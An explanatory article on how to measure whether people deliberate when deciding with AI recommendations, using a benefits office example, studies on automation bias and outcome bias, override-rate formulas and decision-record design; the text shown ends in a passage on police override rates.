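# Measuring the quality of human decisions made with AI assistance

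## What counts as a deliberate decision, and why a human signature does not prove one

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after receiving a recommendation, analysis or draft from an AI system. For example, a benefits officer opens a claim for housing support and sees that the AI recommends refusing it because the household's income appears to exceed the limit. She clicks "accept", and a refusal letter goes out with her signature. The signed letter would be the same whether she had opened the payslips, worked out the income herself, considered whether an exception applied and concluded that refusal was right, or had clicked "accept" four seconds after the page loaded.

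Measuring the quality of AI-assisted decisions starts with distinguishing deliberate decisions from passive ones. In a deliberate decision, the person examined the case, could have decided otherwise, and can say why they did not. In a passive decision, the person adopted the AI's output without examining the case. Agreeing with the AI does not make a decision passive. An officer who checks the payslips and then accepts the AI's refusal has deliberated. But an officer who has ninety seconds per file, and whose supervisor queries every departure from the AI's output, may read quickly enough to examine the case and still have no real choice.

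One cause of passive decisions is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers. Working conditions can produce the same behaviour in an alert person. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for public officials to rely on the system, and warns policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgment.

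### Outcome, use of advice and process

An auditor of the benefits office could measure how decisions turn out, how officers use the AI's advice, or how they think. To measure outcomes, the auditor would check whether the final decision matched the correct answer (the ground truth), or look at what followed from the decision. Appropriate reliance on the AI's advice means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. To measure how an officer thinks, the auditor would look at what the officer examined, which options she compared and how she reasoned.

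A person can easily sign a decision without having made it deliberately. Suppose four officers each decide the same 20 claims with an AI's recommendations. The AI is right about 18 of them and wrongly recommends paying the other two, which rest on forged payslips.

| Officer | What the officer does | Right decisions | AI errors corrected | Files examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts all 20 recommendations unread | 18 | 0 of 2 | None |
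| B | Reads everything, spots both forgeries, wrongly doubts two genuine payslips | 18 | 2 of 2 | All |
| C | Overrides two recommendations on a hunch about the claimants' names and happens to hit both errors | 20 | 2 of 2 | None |
| D | Reads everything, finds the forgeries convincing, accepts all 20 | 18 | 0 of 2 | All |

Officer A has a respectable score but caught none of the errors. Officer C has a perfect score and used the advice flawlessly, but followed a very poor process. Officer D is hard to assess from the decision log because her entries are identical to Officer A's. Good use of advice can also lead to a bad outcome, as when an officer rightly rejects an award that the AI has miscalculated but substitutes a wrong figure of her own. This can happen only when there are more than two possible answers. On a single yes-or-no claim, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so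 outcome and use of advice diverge only over a series of cases.

### Why a good result does not prove a good decision

People who judge a decision afterwards usually know how it turned out, and this biases their view of the thinking behind it, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates a set of short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

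Each student saw both versions, some way apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, though the change of design makes the two ranges hard to compare directly. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64.

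In the benefits office this distorts judgment in both directions. When a tribunal overturns a refusal, the officer looks careless even if she weighed everything in the file. If a year passes without appeals, an officer who accepts recommendations without reading them looks diligent. Baron and Hershey do accept that outcomes can be evidence. A bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision if the evaluator cannot tell what the decision-maker knew, and people can learn about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. Forty overturned refusals would therefore be worth an inquiry, though a single one proves little about an officer.

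Judging a decision without its outcome requires some account of what a good process contains. Decision analysis, the discipline that the engineer Ronald Howard named in 1964, offers one. As Strategic Decisions Group's *The Clarity Test* recounts, Howard rested any decision on what the decider wants, what she can do and what she knows, and he held that people should judge it by the process and information of the time. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, expand this into six requirements, which translate to the housing claim roughly as follows:

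- An appropriate frame, meaning the purpose, scope and perspective of the decision. The officer might be asking whether this income exceeds the limit, or whether this household qualifies under any rule.
- Creative alternatives. Besides granting and refusing, she might grant in part or ask for another document.
- Relevant and reliable information, including how uncertain it is.
- Clear values and trade-offs, here between wrongly refusing a family and wrongly paying one.
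- Sound reasoning that she could state and defend.
- Commitment to action, so that somebody carries the decision out.

Spetzler and colleagues draw these as links in a chain because a decision is only as good as the weakest one. They consider a link complete once further effort on it would no longer be worthwhile, so an officer with a simple case can deliberate properly in a few minutes.

Spetzler and colleagues also describe an "advocacy/approval trap", in which a project's champion brings executives a single proposal, controls the information about it and mentions no alternatives. The executives must find a flaw or approve. An AI recommendation puts the benefits officer in a similar position, because it comes with the question already framed, the evidence already selected and only one option. Spetzler and colleagues designed their process for large corporate choices and support it with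 consulting experience, so its six requirements work better as a guide to what a record of deliberation should cover than as a tested scale.

### What experiments have found about people and AI together

Most experiments on AI assistance have measured outcomes, and their results do not support the idea that a person with an AI must decide better than either would alone. Researchers call that result complementarity, or synergy, when it does occur. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI combinations outperformed people working alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever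 was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had tested the same interface on different tasks with an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

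Those experiments mostly used older predictive systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built a meta-analysis of experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and update the results. Its run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results were better where people and AI divided the work into separate sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations. The newer one associates explanations with larger gains over unaided people, but Vaccaro and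 colleagues treat all such comparisons as exploratory. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers per stage.

Neither analysis measures deliberation. A combined score of 69% on hotel reviews could come from people who thought hard and judged badly or from people who barely looked.

### The case for deferring, and the replies

These findings are the best argument for passive decisions. Suppose an organisation wants as many correct decisions as possible, the AI is more accurate than its staff, and the staff cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Each override is then more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. In the hotel-review figures, human involvement reduced the number of correct answers by about 40 in every 1,000. Deferring to the AI is rational under these assumptions, and careful review only adds expense.

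The argument works if staff cannot tell when the AI is wrong, but the AI's higher overall accuracy does not show that they can't. An officer who is less accurate than the AI on average may still be better on the few claims where a document looks odd, and overriding the AI only on those claims would increase the number of correct decisions. Each workplace would need to measure whether its officers can do this. Four further replies to the argument hold, to varying degrees, even where the AI is more accurate overall.

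Accuracy counts all errors alike, but some do far more harm than others. Imagine 100 claims in which the AI wrongly refuses two families. Careful officers correct one of those refusals but also delay three sound awards by asking for needless documents, so the number of errors rises from two to four. If a wrongful refusal does ten times the harm of a delay, total harm falls from 20 units to 13. Had the officers corrected neither refusal, it would have risen to 23. This reply therefore depends on whether reviewers catch the serious errors, and an organisation that relies on it must measure how often reviewers catch errors of each severity and how much harm their mistaken overrides do. Spatola found that people who had come to rely on direct answers from a system grew worse at noticing even its obvious errors, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers will catch the serious ones.

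Accountability to the person affected does not depend on accuracy. A family that loses its housing support can reasonably expect someone to explain the refusal and to have had the power to prevent it. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, makes a parallel point about medicine, where clinicians must justify their diagnostic reasoning and take responsibility for the result. An official who signs without the power to prevent the decision is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the larger system fails. An organisation that relies on this argument must measure whether reviewers can give reasons specific to the case and have the time and authority to decide differently, as the law sometimes requires.

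The AI may also fail to account for values that matter to the decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count judgments about justice and fairness among the tasks of human oversight. A system that predicts eligibility perfectly might still fail to identify when hardship justifies an exception, and scoring its answers against eligibility would never reveal this. Such judgments often have no ground truth, so the organisation has to record people's value-based reasons for departing from the AI. It also has to check whether they apply those reasons evenly to similar claimants, because human overseers can introduce their own biases, as Gaube and colleagues note.

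The last reply is that people who always defer may lose the skill to take over when the system fails. For this reason, airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. Testing this claim requires measuring people's unaided work over time. The pooled experiments do not do this, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish effects on skill retention.

When none of these replies applies, the argument for deference holds, and the organisation would do better to automate the step openly than to collect signatures. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

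### Three indicators of deliberation

Fregosi and colleagues observe that research on AI in clinical decisions has focused on accuracy, trust and reliance, and largely overlooked whether users remain active and accountable. Proposals to fill that gap most often use three indicators.

Willingness to disagree is supposed to show whether a person forms a judgment separate from the AI's and will act on it. It is usually judged by overrides, but by that test Officer C's hunches would count as independence and Officer D's careful agreement would count as a lack of it.

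A person's ability to justify a decision is supposed to show whether they examined the case. An officer who has read the payslips can say which figure decided the case and what would have changed her mind. A fluent paraphrase of the AI's summary is weaker evidence, because she could produce it without opening the file.

Quality of debate applies when a panel or team decides. It is meant to show whether the group considered real alternatives and objections to the AI's proposal before accepting it. Several decision-support designs apply this idea by having the software present competing answers or objections to the user's first view. These designs are based on the assumption that well-structured disagreement protects people from over-reliance, but Fregosi and colleagues point out that studies have rarely assessed whether the user still makes the decision.

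## What to record for each decision

If the office logs only the AI's recommendation and the final decision, it cannot distinguish Officer A, who read nothing, from Officer D, who read every file. It also has to record what each officer thought before she saw the AI's answer, and enough about the claim for someone else to check it later. A usable record has eight fields.

| Field | What to store | What fails without it |
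|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim number, a code for the officer, and a copy of the file as it stood that day | Nobody can re-review the decision or compare officers |
| First judgement | The officer's own answer, locked before the AI's appears | A changed mind looks like agreement from the start, so nobody can measure the AI's influence |
| Confidence | How sure she was of that first answer | Giving up a firm view looks the same as giving up a guess |
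| AI recommendation | The answer, whatever else the screen showed, and the system's version | Nobody can count overrides, and an old version's errors count against a new one |
| Final decision | The answer that went out | There is nothing to score |
| Reason | The evidence that settled the case | Nobody can check whether she can justify the decision |
| Times | When she opened the file, gave her first answer, saw the recommendation and decided | Advice that arrived too late counts as advice |
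| Outcome | The right answer, and how the office established it | Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance are all out of reach |

A confidence field should start empty, so that an untouched default can't be mistaken for an answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs with an AI's help and marked on a slider how likely each finding was. The slider started at 0%, and about three quarters of the answers stayed there. The researchers could not tell whether a radiologist was certain that a finding was absent or had never touched the slider.

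The same experiment shows why the record should include what was on the screen. The AI scored each finding, and a red triangle appeared beside any that scored 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored just above 60% and only 20% of those just below it. The scores in the two groups were nearly the same, so the triangle probably caused most of the difference.

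The times when the advice appeared and the person answered matter because people often decide before the advice arrives. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment on medical emergencies in which the recommendation appeared after a delay. Participants had already answered and moved on in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, and in 31 of the 102 with a wrong one. Without time stamps, an analyst would credit or blame the AI for these decisions, about a third of the total, even though the participants never saw its advice.

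### A worked example of 1,000 claims

Suppose the benefits office keeps the full record for 1,000 yes-or-no claims. The AI is right on 900 of them, and the officers' first judgements are right on 800.

| First judgement | AI | Final decision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (officer switches to the AI's answer) | 126 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (officer keeps her own) | 54 |
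| Right | Wrong | Right (officer keeps her own) | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (officer switches to the AI's answer) | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

The officers make 720 + 126 + 48 = 894 right decisions, 94 more than they made unaided and six fewer than the AI would have made alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists eight possible combinations of right and wrong answers. Two of them are missing here because the example assumes that no officer changes an answer that matches the AI's.

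Without the first-judgement column, the office would know that officers accepted 52 of the AI's 100 errors, but not that they had first judged 20 of those claims wrongly themselves and the other 32 correctly. Training in how to spot a forged payslip might help with the 20, but it would do little for the 32, where officers replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one.

### Judge-first and AI-first

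In a judge-first (or "sequential") procedure, the officer records a judgement, sees the AI's recommendation, and then decides. In an AI-first (or "concurrent") procedure, she sees the file and the recommendation together. Experimenters prefer judge-first because only it fills the first-judgement column. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used judge-first and four used AI-first, including some that used both. Ordinary casework is mostly AI-first because the recommendation is already on the screen when the officer opens the file, so there is no way to find out afterwards what she would have decided without it.

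Asking people for a first judgement also changes what they do with the advice. Fogliato and colleagues had radiologists each read 40 X-rays and judge whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's advice before judging, and eight made their own judgement first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the advice first reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

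The extra agreement did not depend on whether the AI was right. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, the AI-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost equal, at 91% and 90%. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap in agreement nearly disappeared, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

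The judge-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the number that had conflicted with the AI. They may have had good reason to trust their own answers, but people also tend to avoid the effort of reconsidering a finished judgement. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance. If reluctance to reconsider explains the 5%, a judge-first procedure protects people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to act on any advice, including good advice.

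Judging first may take longer, but the evidence is unclear. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the fastest radiologist averaged little more than a minute and the slowest over six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference. The judge-first group also rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2). An office should allow some extra time, since officers who normally skim will have to work through the file before they can answer.

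People sometimes change their first answer after consulting AI. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Those without help got 33% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. Those asked to answer on their own first got 38% right, which rose to 67% after they consulted ChatGPT. They consulted it about twice as often as those who had it from the start. The result overstates the benefit of answering first, because ChatGPT's answers were always correct and more consultation could only help. Participants could also skip the first answer. In a real office, the people who skipped it would probably be those in the greatest hurry, whose judgements are the most important to record.

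When the decision is an amount, researchers use the weight of advice instead of counting switches. This is how far the person moved towards the AI's figure, divided by the distance between the person's first figure and the AI's. An officer who first puts an award at 100 a week, sees the AI's 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, reports an average of 0.51 on a normalised version of this measure, and a stronger pull towards the AI under time pressure. Calculating the weight requires a record of the person's first figure, just as counting switches in yes-or-no decisions requires a record of the first answer.

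A sensible compromise is to run judge-first on a random sample of claims and leave the rest AI-first. The software should pick the sample, since officers might choose the easy files, and it should lock the officer's first answer before it reveals the recommendation. The sample also has to be big enough to show how often officers keep a correct answer when the AI recommends a wrong one. In the example, only the officer was right in 80 of 1,000 judge-first claims, so a sample of 100 would contain about eight such cases, which is too few. An office with 10,000 claims a year could get 1,000 by sampling one in ten.

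Officers will know when the AI's answer is hidden and may work harder on those files. Because the sample is random, the office can check for this by comparing how often final decisions match the AI's in the sample and in other files. If they match in 90% of sampled files and 96% of the others, the sample understates the AI's influence on ordinary work.

### Staying put, and an alternative that uses a tie-breaker

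A first judgement mainly reveals how people respond when the AI contradicts them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

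People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they should have and 20% of the time when they should not have. The 80% rate of correctly rejecting the AI's answer therefore mostly reflects a tendency to keep their own answer, with only a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, this tendency caused more errors than it prevented.

These rates are partly estimates. In four of the 10 datasets, the people who received advice had not recorded a first judgement, so Berger and colleagues inferred how many had switched by comparing them with a separate group who worked without the AI. Researchers can estimate an average this way, but they cannot tell which individuals changed their minds.

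Berger and colleagues propose an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree. The person and the AI judge the case independently, so no one has to weigh advice. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. Berger's team simulated this by pairing up people who had judged the same case unaided. It beat the usual arrangement in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The drawback is that tie-breaks take up a second person's time. The reported tie-break rates run from 22% to 49% of cases, although the supplementary table gives 20% for expert endoscopists.

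The gain comes entirely from cases where the AI is right. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, while only 34% of people advised directly by the AI took its advice when it was correct. But tie-breakers rejected a wrong AI in only 47% of disagreements, while 80% of advised people kept their own answer. A case that misleads the AI often misleads people too, so the second person tends to repeat the AI's mistake. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. An office whose worst harms come from the AI's errors has reason to be cautious about adopting the tie-break method.

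Whether the method helps also depends on how well staff already use advice. In the 1,000-claim example, 740 claims would go straight through, including the 20 where officer and AI are both wrong, and 260 would go to a tie-breaker. At the average rates that Berger and colleagues found, the office would get about 885 decisions right. Officers who responded to advice like the people in those datasets would get only about 845 right without the tie-breaker, so the change would be well worth making for them. The officers in the example already get 894 right, because they switch far more readily when the AI is right. The tie-breaker would give them 260 extra reviews and a slightly worse result. An office cannot know which group its staff resemble until it has recorded some first judgements.

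In the simulation, people did worse with a weak tie-breaker than with ordinary AI advice, and much better with a strong one, which suggests giving the job to senior staff. In three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, the tie-break method did worse than advice that came with explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy. People working alone were right on only 51% of those reviews, so a human tie-breaker was little better than chance.

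A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the method with a majority vote of three people. The method was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that the method works best when the AI is about as accurate as the people or slightly better, and when the AI and the people make different mistakes. All of this rests on existing data, and the simulated tie-breakers did not know they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was contested and might treat it differently.

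### Establishing the right answer

Ground truth sometimes becomes available without extra work. In the datasets above, tissue tests identified the bowel lesions, and later records showed which offenders were rearrested. For a housing claim, the equivalent might be a tax record that arrives months afterwards. Such outcomes are slow, and they may measure something slightly different from what the office wants to know. A rearrest depends on the actions of the police as well as the offender, and tribunal rulings cover only claimants who appeal. The outcome also has to bear on the facts at the time of the decision, since a household that loses its income in June may not have been eligible in March.

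If no later event shows whether a decision was right, the office can ask a panel of experts. Fogliato and colleagues took their answer key from 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image independently, and counted a finding as present if at least half of them reported it. The radiologists' agreement was weak, at 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately picked hard images, which lowers the figure, but a radiologist who contradicts a panel like that may well be right. An office that relies on a panel should report how closely its members agreed. It should also repeat the analysis on the clear cases alone, as Fogliato and colleagues did.

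A cheaper method is re-review, in which another officer decides a closed file from the beginning without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision. If she sees the recommendation, it may sway her too, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. The office should choose the files at random. In the example, if it re-reviewed only the decisions that went against the AI, it would examine 102 claims and find 54 mistakes by its officers, but it would miss all 52 of the AI's errors that officers had accepted.

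The reviewer also needs more time or expertise than the original officer had. Suppose she is no more accurate than the officers' first judgements, getting 800 of the 1,000 claims right, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. An AI that is right 90% of the time would then match her answers on only 740 claims and score 74%, because many of the errors counted against it would be hers.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

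A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The lender therefore can't identify wrongful rejections, including those a loan officer made by overriding the AI.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to measure part of what is missing. For each case, a random draw determines whether the human decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. Take a lender with 1,000 applicants in each group, using invented figures:

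| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 400 | 380 |

Some number of applicants in each group, G, would repay a loan if they got one. Nobody knows G, but it should be about the same in both groups because the draw was random. Staff without the AI wrongly rejected G − 540 good applicants, and staff with the AI wrongly rejected G − 570. G cancels when we subtract, leaving 30 fewer wrongful rejections with the AI. There were also 10 fewer defaults, so staff with the AI made 40 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants. The lender still doesn't know how many errors either group made in total.

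The two kinds of error need not count equally. If *w* is the harm of a wrongful rejection relative to that of a default, then:

change in total harm = change in accepted defaulters − *w* × change in accepted repayers

With *w* = 1 this gives −10 − 30 = −40. If a wrongful rejection does twice the harm of a default, it gives −70.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random subset of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from a simple risk-scoring formula. The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

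The bail trial also shows that researchers can measure the AI's average influence by withholding advice at random, without anyone recording a first judgement. However, this method cannot show which decisions the advice changed.

The method relies on assumptions that an office could easily violate. One is that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. If a judge tells an arrestee that the formula rated him dangerous, the arrestee may behave differently as a result. Another is that the advice in one case does not affect the next. A loan officer who sees the AI's recommendation on one application may use what he learned on another where the recommendation is hidden, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike than they should.

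The method defines an error only by what would have happened had the person been released, or had the applicant received the loan, so it treats someone who would offend whatever the judge decided in the same way as someone whom cash bail would have stopped. Because no group of cases went to the formula alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range for how it would compare with the judge. That range was narrow enough for them to conclude that the formula alone would do worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it.

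### When there is no correct answer

For some decisions, such as hardship exceptions, no later event or panel can supply a right answer. The office can still count how often officers first disagree with the AI, how often they switch and how often the final decision matches its recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that neither agreement nor switching shows whether people were right to rely on the AI.

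Without the outcomes, we can't tell from the 1,000-claim example whether the AI's advice helped or harmed the officers' decisions. The remaining data contain 260 first disagreements, 158 switches to the AI's answer and 898 final decisions that match the AI. If the correct answer were reversed in all 260 disagreements, these three counts would stay the same. But the officers would have started with 900 right answers and finished with 806, so the advice that had seemed to help them would have made their decisions much worse.

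The office can also give the same file to several officers and see whether they reach the same decision. Consistency matters when similar families should be treated alike, but an AI can produce it by swaying everyone in the same direction. In the X-ray experiment, the AI-first radiologists agreed with one another more than the judge-first group did (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49), but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. To measure how consistent its officers' own judgements are, the office should compare their first answers.

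## How often people disagree with the AI

With a full record of its 1,000 claims, the benefits office can count how often the officers' first judgements disagreed with the AI and how often their final decisions did.

| Rate | What the office counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreement rate | First judgements that differ from the AI's recommendation | 260 of 1,000, or 26.0% |
| Switch rate | Initial disagreements in which the officer then adopts the AI's answer | 158 of 260, or 60.8% |
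| Override rate | Final decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation | 102 of 1,000, or 10.2% |
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's recommendation | 898 of 1,000, or 89.8% |

An office that never recorded first judgements can calculate only the override and agreement rates, which always add up to 100%. The agreement rate overstates the AI's influence because it includes decisions in which the officer had already reached the same answer on her own. She had done so in 740 of the 898 decisions that matched the AI's answer, and changed her mind in only 158.

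When the decision is an amount, the weight of advice replaces the switch rate:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (AI's figure − first figure)

An officer who moves from 100 to 110 when the AI recommended 140 has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she kept her own figure, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. If her first figure equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero and the office has to leave the claim out. If the two figures are close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, moving from 100 to 105 when the AI recommended 102 gives 2.5. The office should look at the spread of weights as well as the mean, because a team in which everyone moves halfway has the same average as one in which half the officers ignore the AI and half copy it.

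### Why the override rate misleads

The AI is wrong on 10% of the claims, and the officers override 10.2% of its recommendations. Only 48 of the 102 overrides were right, so a manager would be wrong to conclude from the two similar rates that the officers were catching the AI's mistakes. Because the claims are yes-or-no decisions, every right override fixes an error, but the 54 wrong overrides introduced more errors than the officers fixed. This left them slightly less accurate than the AI alone, at 89.4% against 90%.

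Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how much an override rate leaves open. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *A* the share of recommendations that people follow, which is the agreement rate. People override the rest, *O* = 1 − *A*. If *c* is the share of all decisions that are right overrides, then *O* − *c* is the share that are wrong overrides, and

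final accuracy = *p* + *c* − (*O* − *c*) = *p* − *O* + 2*c*

At best, people override the AI's errors before anything else. The errors make up 1 − *p* of the cases, so *c* is either *O* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. At worst, they override the correct recommendations first, and *c* is zero unless they override so often that they run out of correct ones. Putting these values into the equation gives the full range:

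|*A* + *p* − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |*A* − *p*|

For the benefits office, with *A* = 0.898 and *p* = 0.9, final accuracy could be anywhere from 79.8% to 99.8%. Officers with the same override rate could make anywhere from 2 to 202 mistakes in 1,000 claims.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate what happens when people cannot tell good recommendations from bad and override at random. Expected accuracy is then *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*), or 81.8% here, because only about 10 of the 102 overrides would be right. The officers got 48 right, so they were better than chance at spotting the AI's errors. They were still less accurate than the AI, because beating it would require more than half of their overrides to be right.

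An override can be right only when the AI is wrong, so if people override the AI more than twice as often as it errs, most of their overrides must be wrong. For example, if an AI is right 90% of the time, a team that overrides more than 20% of its recommendations is certain to do worse than the AI alone.

The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether people improve on the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time and people overrode 14.1% of its recommendations. Wrong overrides made up 10.0% of all decisions and right ones 4.1%, so accuracy fell to 61.5%, about what random overriding would have produced. In an experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues ran themselves, the AI was right 57.1% of the time and people who were given no explanations overrode 40.4% of its recommendations, nearly three times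 the rate in the first experiment. Right overrides made up 21.4% of decisions and wrong ones 19.0%, so accuracy rose to 59.5%.

A rise in accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose officers overrode 10.2% of recommendations at random, then stopped altogether because the office added explanations to the screen. Accuracy would rise from about 82% to 90%, although nobody had become better at judging claims. In a small sample, people can also appear to beat the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that people who randomly override five of 100 recommendations from an AI that is 60% accurate have a 31% chance of appearing to beat it.

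These formulas hold only for decisions with two possible answers, where rejecting a wrong recommendation always yields the right one.

### What override rate to expect

An office can work out a plausible range for its override rate if it knows how often the AI is wrong and how accurate its officers are without help. It can estimate the AI's error rate by re-reviewing random files, and the officers' accuracy from their first judgements. In the example, the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the officers are right 80% of the time without help.

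If officers ignored the AI completely, they would override it whenever their own answer differed. When their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, this happens in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of claims, the initial disagreement rate in the example. The rate would be lower if officers and the AI tended to get the same difficult claims wrong.

If officers instead made the best possible use of their first judgements, they would override the AI only where they had been right and it had been wrong, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of claims. They could override slightly more by looking again at the 2% where both were wrong. The office might therefore expect careful officers to override between 8% of recommendations and the 20% limit beyond which they cannot beat the AI. The actual rate of 10.2% is within this range, yet the officers still do slightly worse than the AI, so a rate within the range doesn't prove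 good judgement. A rate outside it is a reason to review files.

An override rate below the range limits how many of the AI's errors officers could have corrected. If officers overrode only 3% of the 1,000 recommendations, they corrected at most 30 of the AI's 100 errors and left at least 70. Officers working alone would have decided 80 of those 100 claims correctly, so at least 50 families received a wrong decision that an unaided officer would have got right. At an override rate of 1%, final accuracy must be between 89% and 91%, so human review can add at most one percentage point to the AI's 90%.

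Even an override rate near zero does not prove that officers approved claims unread. Officer D, who read every file, overrode nothing. If the AI were wrong only once in 200 claims, careful officers would rarely need to override it. A small batch may also contain no overrides by chance. An officer who normally overrides 10% of recommendations has a 12% chance of overriding none in a batch of 20. Over 100 claims, that chance falls to about three in 100,000.

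### Override rates in police work, medicine and programming

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess whether a woman who reports domestic violence is likely to be abused again. Officers enter answers to 35 questions, and VioGén assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Spain trains officers to overrule the risk level when the evidence warrants it, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so it may describe practice from a decade ago. Spain has since announced a new version that can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*,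 2025).

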